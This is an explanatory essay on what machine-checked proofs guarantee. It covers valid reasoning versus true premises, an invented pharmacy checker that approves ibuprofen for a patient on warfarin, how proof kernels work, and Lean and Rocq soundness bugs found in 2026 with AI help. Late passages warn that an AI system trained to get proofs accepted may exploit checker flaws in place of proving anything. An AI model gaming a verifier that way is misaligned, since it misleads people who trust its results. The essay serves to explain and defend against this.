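# What a machine-checked proof guarantees, and what it leaves to the truth of its premises

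## Valid reasoning and true premises

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Mathematicians use such proofs for results that are too long or too delicate for referees to check by hand. Engineers use them to show that software, such as a compiler or the core of an operating system, meets a written requirement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) lists the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, among the landmarks. A program can also check what follows from rules about medicines or taxes, if someone writes those rules in a formal language. The question is how much of the certainty of a mathematical proof carries over to such cases.

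A small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a conclusion only if the conclusion follows from stated premises by fixed rules of inference, and everything else relies on its result. A premise is a general rule, definition or recorded fact that a proof takes as given. Mejari and colleagues begin with a very small example in Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs. The premise is that some real number ρ is less than 1, and the conclusion is that 1 − ρ is greater than 0. Lean's kernel accepts the proof, but it does not check whether an actual quantity, such as the measured gain of an amplifier, is less than 1.

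### Validity and truth

An inference is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. Validity does not require the premises or the conclusion to be true in fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. Both premises and the conclusion are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were.

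It is just as easy to write an invalid argument whose statements are all true. Valdosta State University's logic text *Deductions and Validity* gives one whose last premise is "Beijing is in China" and whose conclusion is "Paris is in France". If Paris declared independence from the rest of France, the premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false, so the premises don't support the conclusion.

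Most logicians hold that an argument's validity depends only on its form. Replacing the toasters and the gold in the first argument with letters gives "all A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C", which is valid whatever the letters stand for. A machine can therefore check the argument by comparing the forms of its sentences, without any information about toasters or gold.

A person infers at once from "Juan is a bachelor" that Juan is not married. Logicians disagree about whether this inference is valid as it stands, and some say it has a hidden premise, "all bachelors are unmarried". Whichever side is right, a kernel checks only form, so it rejects the step unless someone has written down that premise or a definition of "bachelor" that implies it. A pharmacist's background knowledge, such as the fact that ibuprofen belongs to the same family of drugs as aspirin, must also be written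 down before a proof can use it.

### Two uses of the word "sound"

Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. A sound argument therefore has a true conclusion. The toaster argument is valid but not sound. Mathematical logicians apply the word to a calculus, which is a system of axioms and rules for deriving formulas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a calculus is sound if and only if every theorem derivable from its axioms is valid. A single formula is valid if it is true under every admissible assignment of meanings to its symbols.

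Logicians prove a calculus sound piece by piece. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) does this in the usual way. It checks that every axiom is valid and that every rule preserves validity, then concludes by induction that derivations of any length yield only valid results. The same approach works for a program. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker that runs inside an operating system and reads proof certificates, which are written records of proofs that a kernel can check without trusting whoever produced them. The soundness proof covers each of the checker's 50 rules, typically by showing that the rule's conclusion follows from its premises.

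None of this work checks the premises that a user later supplies. Given the two toaster premises, a sound checker will accept the toaster conclusion, and it should. But someone who hears that a "sound" system approved a prescription may take the word in the philosophers' sense and wrongly suppose that somebody has checked the facts. The word can also describe a theory. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) distinguishes a sound verifier, which accepts only real derivations, from a sound theory, which proves only true statements. Neither implies the other, because a faultless checker can implement a theory that proves a falsehood, and a buggy checker can implement a sound theory.

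From here on, "sound" describes only a logic or a checker that never lets an invalid inference through. Premises are true or false.

### A pharmacy checker

To reason formally about part of the world, people first have to write a domain model, which consists of the vocabulary, rules and facts that represent that part. They also need a specification, a formal statement of what a system must do or must never do. The following example is invented and far simpler than any real pharmacy system.

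A pharmacy installs a program that looks for a proof before each sale. Under the specification, the program must never release a drug unless the kernel has accepted a proof that the pharmacy may dispense that drug to that patient. The domain model contains a single rule. The pharmacy may dispense a drug if the patient has a valid prescription for it, the record shows no allergy to it, and the interaction list does not pair it with any drug the patient takes. In symbols, for every patient p and every drug d:

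Prescribed(p, d) ∧ ¬Allergy(p, d) ∧ ¬Listed(p, d) → MayDispense(p, d)

Here ∧ is "and", ¬ is "not", the arrow is "if … then", and Listed(p, d) means that the interaction list pairs d with at least one drug in p's record.

The patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows the clotting of blood. A dentist who does not know about the warfarin has prescribed ibuprofen after an extraction. The patient's record shows the prescription, the warfarin and an allergy to penicillin. The interaction list pairs warfarin with aspirin, with amiodarone (a heart drug) and with several antibiotics, but whoever compiled it left out ibuprofen. The program finds this proof:

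1. Warfarin is the only drug the patient takes, and the list does not pair warfarin with ibuprofen. So the list does not pair ibuprofen with any drug the patient takes.
2. The patient has a valid prescription for ibuprofen, and the record shows no allergy to it. Together with step 1, this meets all the conditions of the rule.
3. The rule holds for every patient and every drug, so it holds for this patient and ibuprofen. Therefore the pharmacy may dispense ibuprofen.

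The proof treats the record and the list as complete, so a missing entry counts as a "no" (logicians call this closed-world reasoning). Under that convention, every step is valid and the kernel accepts the proof.

The advice is still dangerous. Britain's NHS, in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, tells patients not to take aspirin or ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed, because both increase the chance of bleeding. Harvard Health's *Arthritis pain relief while taking warfarin* explains that ibuprofen can erode the stomach's protective lining and also makes blood less likely to clot, by a different mechanism from warfarin's.

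A Danish cohort study, *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2025), gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It covered 51,794 patients who started oral anticoagulants after a clot in a vein. EMJ's *Increased Bleeding Risk with Painkillers in Blood Clot Patients* gives the study's hazard ratio for ibuprofen as 1.79, meaning that bleeding occurred at nearly 1.8 times the rate found without such painkillers, after statistical adjustment. This figure is observational and applies to oral anticoagulants as a group, so it does not measure the effect for warfarin alone.

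Where the mistake lies depends on what "may dispense" means. If it means that dispensing is safe, the facts in the proof are all true (the list does lack the pair), but the rule is false, because this patient meets its conditions and is not safe. If the author had instead written the last condition as "the drug does not interact with any drug the patient takes", the rule would be closer to the truth, but to apply it the program would need the false premise that ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin. If "may dispense" means only that the pharmacy's written policy permits the sale, the premises and conclusion are all true, and the mistake is taking the conclusion for medical advice. On every reading, the kernel accepts the proof and the patient's risk of bleeding is the same.

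### Verification and validation

In software engineering terms, the pharmacy has verified its system but neglected to validate it. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the engineer Barry Boehm with putting the difference as two questions in 1984. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" The kernel's check is an unusually strict form of verification. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that the domain model and the specification fit the world and the intention behind them. The pharmacy could, for example, compare the interaction list with a standard reference work, or run the rule on past patients who bled.

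The formal definitions are less clear than the two questions. Course slides from UC Irvine, using the definitions in Boehm's article, describe validation as an evaluation at the end of development "to ensure compliance with software requirements". Read literally, that would let the pharmacy checker pass, since its requirements mention only listed interactions and it handles those correctly. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a report on the Space Shuttle's software, sets a harder test. It defines verification as proving that the software corresponds to its specification, and validation as proving that the system meets its operational goals. NASA's software handbook also applies validation to the requirements themselves, to make sure they define the right behaviours. A reviewer working to that standard would at least have a reason to ask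 who compiled the interaction list and from what sources.

According to the National Academies, practitioners had stopped trying to separate verification from validation and ran them as one effort. That may be sensible when both consist of reviews and tests, but it suits machine-checked proof poorly, because verification can be complete before validation has begun. The etymology of "verification" doesn't clarify the distinction either. The word comes from the Latin *veritas*, truth, but the pharmacy has verified its conclusion from a rule that is false if "may dispense" means "safe".

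Writing a formal proof can also expose a premise that nobody had stated. Mejari and colleagues formalized a textbook lemma about recovering the noise that drives a system from the disturbance it produces. The textbook proof swaps the order of an infinite double sum without comment. In Lean, the swap has to be justified, and this turned out to need an extra condition. Under the book's assumptions about the noise, that condition holds with probability one but can fail for particular noise sequences, so the lemma as worded is slightly too strong. Finding out whether a given noise source in a laboratory satisfies the lemma's premises still requires measurement.

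### The form of the guarantee

A checked proof supports a belief about the world only if other conditions hold. For readers who want to prove theorems, Mejari and colleagues name two: trust in the kernel, and assurance that the formal statement faithfully expresses the intended claim. *LARK* (2026), which concerns AI-written programs for graphics processors, explains why the second matters: "a proof of the wrong statement proves nothing". In that system, two definitions fixed in advance generate the assumptions and outputs that appear in the statement, so none of the AI agents writes the claim to be proved.

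Kang and Kim list four conditions that a proof of a deployed system's safety depends on but does not itself establish. The verifier must be sound. The theory behind the proof must be consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it. The definitions must be adequate, or the proved sentence may not express what people mean by safety. The description that ties the model to the deployed system must also be adequate, or the model may be safe while the system is not.

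This list has consistency where the pharmacy needed truth because Kang and Kim have in mind arithmetical statements that no input, after any number of steps, makes the program do the forbidden thing. If such a statement were false, some input would cause a violation after a finite number of steps, and the theory could prove that the violation occurs by formalizing that finite computation. If the theory had also proved the safety statement, it would be inconsistent. So a consistent theory of this kind never proves a false statement of this form.

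The pharmacy has no such protection. Its rule, its record and its list are consistent with one another, but no computation on them will reveal the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, because nobody entered it. Rules about the world need true premises as well as consistency. They also need coverage, which is the extent to which a rule set accounts for every case and every factor that matters. A rule that omits an important factor will often be false as well, as the pharmacy's is if "may dispense" means "safe". But coverage is worth treating as a separate condition, because people look for the two faults differently. They can check an entry on the list against the evidence, but they have to think of a missing entry before they can find it.

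If one of the conditions fails, the conclusion may still be true. Had the patient's doctor known about the warfarin and agreed to the ibuprofen, the same proof from the same defective list would have ended in acceptable advice. What the failure takes away is the proof as a reason for believing the conclusion. The guarantee that comes with a machine-checked proof about the world is therefore always a conditional one:

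The conclusion holds if the checker is correct, the premises are true, the rules cover the case, the formal statement means what its author intended, and the running system matches the model.

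## What a proof kernel checks, and how the check can fail

The pharmacy's kernel correctly accepted a valid proof. But a kernel is a program and can have bugs, so it can also accept an invalid one. In 2026 people and AI models found several ways to make two widely used kernels do that. How much this matters depends on what a kernel does and how much other software it relies on.

### From search to certificate

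Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one usually takes much less work because each step lists the rule and the earlier steps it uses. So no one has to trust the large program that does the search, provided that it outputs a certificate for a small program to check.

*Keel*, a paper on a checker inside Linux, gives a simple example. Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system, and it first analyses each program to make sure that it cannot write outside its own memory. The example program has an 800-byte buffer. It writes u bytes, where u is from 0 to 800, and then at most 800 − u more, starting where the first write ended. This is safe because u + (800 − u) is always 800. But Linux's analyser tracks the range of each number separately. It calculates that the second write starts between 0 and 800 and has a length between 0 and 800, so the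 write might end at byte 1600, and the analyser rejects the program.

A certificate can rescue the program as follows:

1. Linux writes down the condition under which the program would do harm: 0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800.
2. A solver, which is a large program running outside the core of the operating system, receives this condition and tries to derive a contradiction from it.
3. The solver returns its derivation as a certificate, which here has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The main idea is that u + (800 − u) equals 800, so the condition would require 800 > 800.
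4. The checker makes sure that the certificate assumes only the condition that Linux wrote, that each step follows by its rule from earlier steps, and that the last step is a contradiction. If so, Linux accepts that the write stays inside the buffer.

A bug in the solver can at worst produce a bad certificate, which the checker rejects. Linux then refuses a safe program, which is annoying but not dangerous.

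A bug in the checker is more serious. The checker that *Keel* replaces has about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte found 13 bugs in it while formalizing it. Some of its rules got the arithmetic wrong. For some kinds of step, it accepted the conclusion given in the certificate without checking anything. The researchers showed that a forged certificate could get an unsafe program past the safety check. Their verified replacement rejects the forgeries and runs 1.3 times as fast. It still has a trusted base, which includes the Linux analyser that writes the condition, the formal descriptions of computer arithmetic and of the Linux functions it calls, and the C compiler.

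### Proof-carrying code

The scheme in Linux is a limited form of proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* considers a code consumer who receives a program from a stranger, the code producer, and wants to run it safely at full speed. The consumer sets and publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and what must hold before each one. The policy also states what the program may assume when it starts and what it must ensure before it returns. The producer has to prove that the program obeys this policy.

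Both parties run the same procedure on the machine code to work out the exact statement to prove. The procedure goes backwards through the instructions and computes what must be true before each one. For example, before an instruction that reads memory, the policy must allow the program to read that address, and whatever the later instructions need must hold too. For a loop, the producer supplies an invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop starts over. The procedure combines these requirements into one formula, the verification condition.

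The producer proves this formula and attaches the proof to the code. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it, so a proof about some other program is rejected. Once the proof passes, the code can run any number of times without further checks.

The scheme needs no digital signature. A signature shows who wrote a program, but trustworthy people make mistakes too. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it happens to succeed, the altered code also obeys the policy. (It may no longer do anything useful.)

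According to Necula, the consumer has to trust only the safety policy and the program that checks the proof. No checker can correct a false rule in the policy, such as the false typing rule in SpecialJ, a later system of this kind. In the pharmacy, the producer is the program that searches for proofs. It can be as unreliable as you like, as long as the pharmacy itself sets the rule and the specification.

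### Theorems as a data type, proofs as terms

Linux needs a checker for only one narrow kind of proof, while general-purpose proof assistants have to check proofs about almost anything. There are two main ways to build a proof kernel for these assistants.

The older design comes from a system called LCF, which *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes. In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as integer or string. LCF adds a type called thm, for theorem, and only the logic's rules of inference can create a value of that type. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes a theorem P → Q and a theorem P and returns the theorem Q. Users can write search programs of any size on top of these functions, and the programming language's type checker rejects any program that would create a theorem in another way. So any value of type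 thm must have come from the rules, and the system does not have to store the proof. HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle all work like this. HOL Light's kernel has only about 400 lines of code.

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) instead build the whole proof as a piece of data, called a proof term, and check it afterwards. They treat a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type. A proof of P → Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Modus ponens consists of applying this function, f, to a proof of P, a. The kernel checks that f has type P → Q and that a has type P, and then assigns f(a) the type Q.

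Users rarely write such terms in full. In Lean, a large front end called the elaborator produces them from what the user types. The elaborator has its own type checker, but as Mario Carneiro explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the kernel guards against errors in the elaborator, which is much bigger and more likely to have bugs.

A prover satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it can produce output that a simple program can check. Lean and Rocq satisfy it directly, because anyone can export a proof term and check it with their own kernel. Systems in the LCF tradition can do something similar by logging every inference they make, although Davis and Myreen reported in 2015 that this worked poorly for proofs of tens of thousands of lines. Exporting also prevents the program that produced the proof from interfering with the checker's memory, provided the checker reads a plain file in a separate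 process.

### Why the rules preserve truth

Both designs assume that the rules themselves are right. The soundness theorem for a calculus makes this precise. Write Γ for a set of premises and φ for a conclusion. Γ ⊢ φ means that one can derive φ from Γ by the rules. Γ ⊨ φ means that φ is true in every interpretation in which all of Γ is true. The theorem is:

If Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ.

Logicians prove soundness by the induction described earlier. They show that the axioms are valid and that, for each rule, if the earlier lines of a derivation are true in an interpretation, the line the rule adds is also true in it.

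Modus ponens derives Q from P and P → Q. The implication P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if P and P → Q are both true, Q must also be true, because a false Q would make P → Q false. In the pharmacy's proof, P is the combination of three conditions for selling ibuprofen to the patient, and Q is the permission to sell it.

False is a proposition that is false in every interpretation. By the theorem, if someone derives it from the axioms alone, then no interpretation makes all the axioms true, or a rule is unsound, or the checker has accepted an invalid step. Anyone with a proof of False can prove every other statement, which is why people who find a serious bug in a kernel usually demonstrate it by proving False.

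### What stands behind a kernel

Davis and Myreen name three things to establish before trusting a theorem prover: that its logic is sound and consistent, that its source code implements that logic faithfully, and that the runtime executes the source code correctly. (The runtime is the supporting software that manages memory and the like for a running program.)

A consistent system cannot prove the statement that expresses its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it applies to the logics of Lean and Rocq. An inconsistent system can prove that statement, because it can prove everything. A proof in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent would therefore be no reason to trust that logic.

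Logicians therefore prove consistency relative to some other system. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) recalls his earlier proof that Lean 3's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory is consistent together with the assumption that, for every number n, there are n inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. Many mathematicians are comfortable with this assumption. The result doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, because Lean's developers have since added features to the kernel, including "nested" data types.

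The source code and the runtime are ordinary software, so one can try to verify them with another prover. Davis and Myreen did this for the Milawa prover, using HOL4 to prove that its logic is sound and that its kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp, implements that logic. The runtime is usually harder to verify, because the source code for common runtimes takes up 15 to 50 megabytes, far more than the kernels that run on them. Davis and Myreen therefore wrote their own runtime, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified 200-line C wrapper. Their final theorem is that Milawa's kernel, running on this runtime, proves only statements that are true in the semantics of its logic.

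HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so Gödel's theorem does not rule out a HOL4 proof that Milawa is sound. The result still relies on HOL4, on a formal model of the processor's instructions, and on the physical processor behaving like the model. But an error now has to go undetected in two provers built by different people in different languages.

Most kernels have nothing comparable. Their developers rely on review and tests, and Carneiro thinks tests are poor at finding soundness bugs, because such bugs are rare and tend to be errors the developer never thought of.

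### False proofs in 2026

According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4's kernel has had soundness bugs. Its developers extended the kernel, partly for speed, and introduced some bugs in the process. Carneiro found one of them while verifying parts of lean4lean, his independent checker for Lean.

In March 2026, a search using Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The Lean result was only weak evidence that no such proofs existed, and by July there were proofs of False in Lean too.

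On 22 July Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean lets users write programs that run while it processes a file, and the bug let such a program make the kernel accept a proof of False. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, this gave attackers no new ability, since a malicious program in the same process already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. For proofs that may be written to deceive, the developers recommend comparator, a tool that exports the proof and checks it separately. The bug did not affect comparator.

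The next bug let a false proof through. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it, as Lawrence Paulson notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic.

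The developers' own account is the best source on what happened, and skybrian quotes it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it as version 4.32.2 the same day.

The fault was in Lean's treatment of nested data types, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. The definition of "tree" then uses "tree" inside "list". The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type. If the data did not use a parameter of the original type, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression in its place, which could therefore be ill-formed. The elaborator would have caught the error, but the exploit sent the definition straight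 to the kernel.

Nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated bug. It failed to check a type name in another kind of expression, so it wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so the false proof got past nanoda only in outdated versions. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find this bug had just become available.

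The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2 confirm that the exploit worked even through comparator, and urge anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. On 20 August the bug was added to the public register of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-72844. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) rates its severity 6.8 out of 10.

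Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, describe them as the release's main news, but version 4.33.1 had already fixed them on 21 August.

One route used the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test is conservative, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored positive results by merging equal expressions into groups. Once it had put A, B and C in one group, it also accepted A and C as equal. Its results therefore depended on the order of the checks, and a crafted input exploited this to build a definition whose type did not match its behaviour.

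Another route exploited a flaw in a test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise two "equal" proofs could yield the numbers 0 and 1, which would prove 0 = 1. For certain ill-formed expressions, the test returned "not a proposition" instead of reporting an error, which disabled this protection.

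The last route was through Lean's runtime, not the kernel's own logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory to determine when the space can be reused. An attacker could make this counter overflow and corrupt the memory the kernel was using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, that was enough to prove False.

The independent checkers did not all fail in the same places:

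| Fault in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of nested types | Free of this bug, but an outdated version accepted the Collatz disproof through another | Has the same bug |
| Order-dependent equality test | Rejects both known exploits | — |
| Wrong answer about propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably free of the bug |
| Overflowing reference counter | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |

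Lean4lean has the same bug in nested types as the official kernel because Carneiro ported that part of his checker from the kernel. A second implementation helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first.

### Compiled evaluation

Some statements can be proved by calculation, such as that a certain large number is prime. A kernel can do the calculation itself by unfolding definitions step by step, but this is slow. Lean therefore offers a command called native_decide, which compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. The kernel doesn't check that axiom, so anyone relying on the proof must also trust the compiler and any fast routine that replaces a function's logical definition.

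In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed how the check can fail. Engineers at the security company were using GPT-5.6 to review code when they found two versions of a string operation that disagreed on an extreme input. The logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the entire original string. The engineers proved the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second with native_decide, then used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

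Trail of Bits adds that this is not a bug in the kernel. The kernel made only valid inferences, but one of its premises was false. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list for this "proof" included the false one, which came from native_decide. A proof that exploits a bug in the kernel may leave no such trace. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. Verified programs also depend on compiled code when they run, so a bug in Lean's runtime could affect lean-zip, a verified compression library.

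Even without native_decide, the official kernel relies on outside code, a library called GMP, for arithmetic on very large numbers. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.1, GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can produce unsound results in rare cases, and the portable Linux releases of Lean had been using version 6.1.2. Kernels that do arithmetic without GMP would catch such errors.

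### How far to trust an acceptance

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have been sceptical of machine-checked proof since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading and criticism. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, 162 of which had proofs checked in Lean. They argue that to accept these proofs, a mathematician must trust the model that wrote them, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that inspecting a program's source code is not enough to trust it, because the compiler may be corrupt. They also warn that a single false statement in a shared library would make every statement provable.

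Part of this is mistaken. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because a certificate is meant to make its origin irrelevant, though readers do have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. DeMillo and Lipton also write that nanoda accepted the Collatz disproof because of "shared architectural blind spots". The postmortem contradicts this, since the two bugs were unrelated and one already had a fix. The bug about propositions would have been a better example for their argument, because the official kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof and no fix existed yet.

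Further checks are useful even though the chain of trust never ends, as Gödel's theorem shows rigorously for the logic itself. Kernels written in different languages go through different compilers, so a corrupt compiler of Thompson's kind would have to affect several of them in compatible ways to go unnoticed. Lean runs a public "arena" to which anyone can submit a kernel, and its list includes kernels in C++, Rust and Lean (Lean, 2026). When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug or a limitation that somebody can investigate.

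Rechecking also partly addresses the worry about shared libraries. Proof terms can be exported and kept, so people can check an old library again with a repaired kernel or a different one, and a false lemma would go undetected only if it passed every such check. Carneiro's checker takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

Lean's developers repaired the Collatz bug impressively fast, within an hour of the report. But we can't infer from a fast repair how long the bug had been there, and a repair protects only the people who install it. A version of nanoda that was a week out of date accepted the disproof.

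The developers also point out that Selsam's three exploits all needed deliberately constructed input. This is a strong reply for a mathematician who writes her own proofs, since she is very unlikely to stumble on such input. It is much weaker when the proofs come from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted. Such a system searches for anything the checker accepts, so it may find a flaw in the checker instead of a proof, and the discoveries of July and August show that current models can find such flaws. According to the Lean notes for version 4.33.0, some of the bugs require a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, while others survive the export of the proof and also affect comparator, unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

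A verified kernel would be better than any of these, but Lean doesn't have one yet. Carneiro has verified parts of lean4lean and describes the theory of inductive types as the largest remaining theoretical gap. Inductive types are data types defined by listing the ways to build their values, and they include the nested types behind the Collatz disproof.

If no one is trying to deceive the kernel, as in most mathematics and engineering, acceptance is still excellent evidence that every step of a proof is valid. A mistake in the premises or in the formal statement is much more likely than a kernel bug that happens to hide an invalid step. If the proof comes from a source that may be gaming the checker, acceptance by one kernel is not enough. The proof should then be in exported form and use no axioms from compiled evaluation, and current versions of at least two kernels that share little code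 should accept it. Some risk would remain even then, as the bug about propositions showed.

The pharmacy's proofs only apply general rules to particular cases and use modus ponens, so its kernel can be simpler than Lean's, without nested data types or clever caching. Such a kernel could be short enough to verify completely. Even then, it would accept a proof that allows the sale of ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin if one of the proof's premises were false.

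## What a false or doubtful premise does to a valid proof

The harm a bad premise does depends on what is wrong with it. Any statement can be proved from premises that contradict one another, so such a proof gives no reason to believe its conclusion. Premises that are consistent but false can lead to false conclusions, although many may still be true. More often, people are fairly sure of every premise but certain of none, and then the conclusion is doubtful too.

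### Contradictory premises

Suppose that the premises include a statement P and also its negation, ¬P. Then any statement Q follows:

1. P is true, by the first premise.
2. So "P or Q" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
3. P is not true, by the second premise.
4. So Q is true, because "P or Q" is true and P is not.

Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and Q can be any statement. The inference also meets the definition of validity, though only vacuously, because contradictory premises are never all true, so there is no situation in which they are true and Q is false. Some logicians find this absurd and have built "paraconsistent" logics that usually reject step 4, but the logics of Lean, Rocq and HOL4 all allow it.

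Hardly anyone writes down P and ¬P side by side. Contradictions more often come from two reasonable rules that clash in a case nobody considered. Suppose the pharmacy adds a rule against giving aspirin to children, because aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in them called Reye's syndrome:

Under16(p) → ¬MayDispense(p, aspirin)

Then a twelve-year-old comes in with a valid prescription for aspirin, which specialists prescribe for a few childhood conditions. The child has no allergies and takes no other drugs. The original rule allows the pharmacy to dispense the aspirin, but the new rule forbids it. Let P be the statement that the pharmacy may dispense aspirin to this child, and let Q be the statement that it may dispense penicillin to the patient on warfarin. Since the rules now imply both P and not P, the kernel accepts a proof of Q, although the patient on warfarin is allergic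 to penicillin and has no prescription for it.

Whether the pharmacy's program would find this proof depends on how it searches. If it starts from the rule for dispensing and looks up each condition, it may never reach the contradiction in the premises. But many automatic provers, like the solver in the Linux example, assume that the goal is false and look for a contradiction. With these premises they would find one, whatever the goal was.

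A single bad axiom can make every formula in a logic provable, including False. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) uses LF, a language in which people can define their own logics. One line of LF is enough to declare such an axiom, as a constant that counts as a proof of every formula. So the sender of a proof must not be able to add axioms.

The sender also shouldn't choose the theorem, because it might be vacuous. For example, "Ibuprofen is safe for every patient who takes warfarin and takes no drugs" is easy to prove because no patient meets both conditions.

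### What a consistency check can find

People can look for contradictions with a satisfiability check. A solver searches for an interpretation that makes all the premises true, which for the pharmacy means an imaginary set of patients, drugs and prescriptions that obeys every rule. If it finds one, the soundness theorem guarantees that the premises are consistent. If it proves that none exists, it can often identify a small group of premises that cannot all be true, which shows people where to start repairs.

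The pharmacy's two rules pass this check if the solver is given only the rules, because both are true in a world where no child ever has a prescription for aspirin. The premises become inconsistent when the twelve-year-old's record is added, so the pharmacy would have to repeat the check every time a record changed. It could also look for trouble in advance by using the solver to check whether the rules allow a patient who meets the conditions of both. The solver would show that they don't, and anyone who knew of a real child on aspirin would see that the rules needed an exception.

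A consistency check would not have revealed the missing entry for ibuprofen. Suppose the domain model includes the false premise that ibuprofen and warfarin do not interact. A world in which they don't interact involves no contradiction, so the solver finds an interpretation and reports that the premises are consistent. This shows that the premises are true in some possible world, but pharmacologists have to determine whether they are true in ours.

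A consistency check can still reveal a false premise if another premise is true and contradicts it. If the pharmacy combined its list with one compiled by other people, and that list included an interaction between the two drugs, the solver would report a contradiction. It could not determine which list was right, and it would miss any error that both lists shared.

### A false rule in proof-carrying code

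In his paper on proof-carrying code, Necula writes that a host can determine "with certainty" that a stranger's program is safe to run. This is true only if the rules in the safety policy are true. SpecialJ, a later system from Cedilla Systems, compiled Java programs to machine code and attached proofs of safety. Its designers wrote rules by hand about the types of Java objects, which the checker took as axioms. League reported in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (2002) that one of these rules was false and that the error had gone undetected for more than three years.

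The rule concerned calls to methods, which are procedures that belong to a class of objects. In memory, an object consists of its data and a pointer to a table of its class's methods. To call the method toString on an object x, a program does the following:

1. It follows the pointer from x to the table.
2. It looks up the address of toString in the table.
3. It runs the code at that address and passes x to it.

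A method's code expects the data of its own class. As League explains in *Typed compilation of objects* (2003), a program must therefore pass the method the object it was taken from, or another object of the same actual class. SpecialJ's types recorded only the class the programmer had declared. The false rule allowed a program to take toString from one object and run it on another, as long as both had the same declared class.

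League shows how an attacker could use this. Objects of class Ref hold the address of a byte array, and Ref's toString writes 42 into position 13 of that array. Objects of class Int hold an integer where a Ref holds the address. The attacker declares both simply as objects, takes toString from a Ref and runs it on an Int. The code treats the integer as an address and writes 42 a few bytes beyond it. By choosing the integer, the attacker chooses which part of memory to overwrite. Given the false rule, every step in the proof that this program is safe would be valid.

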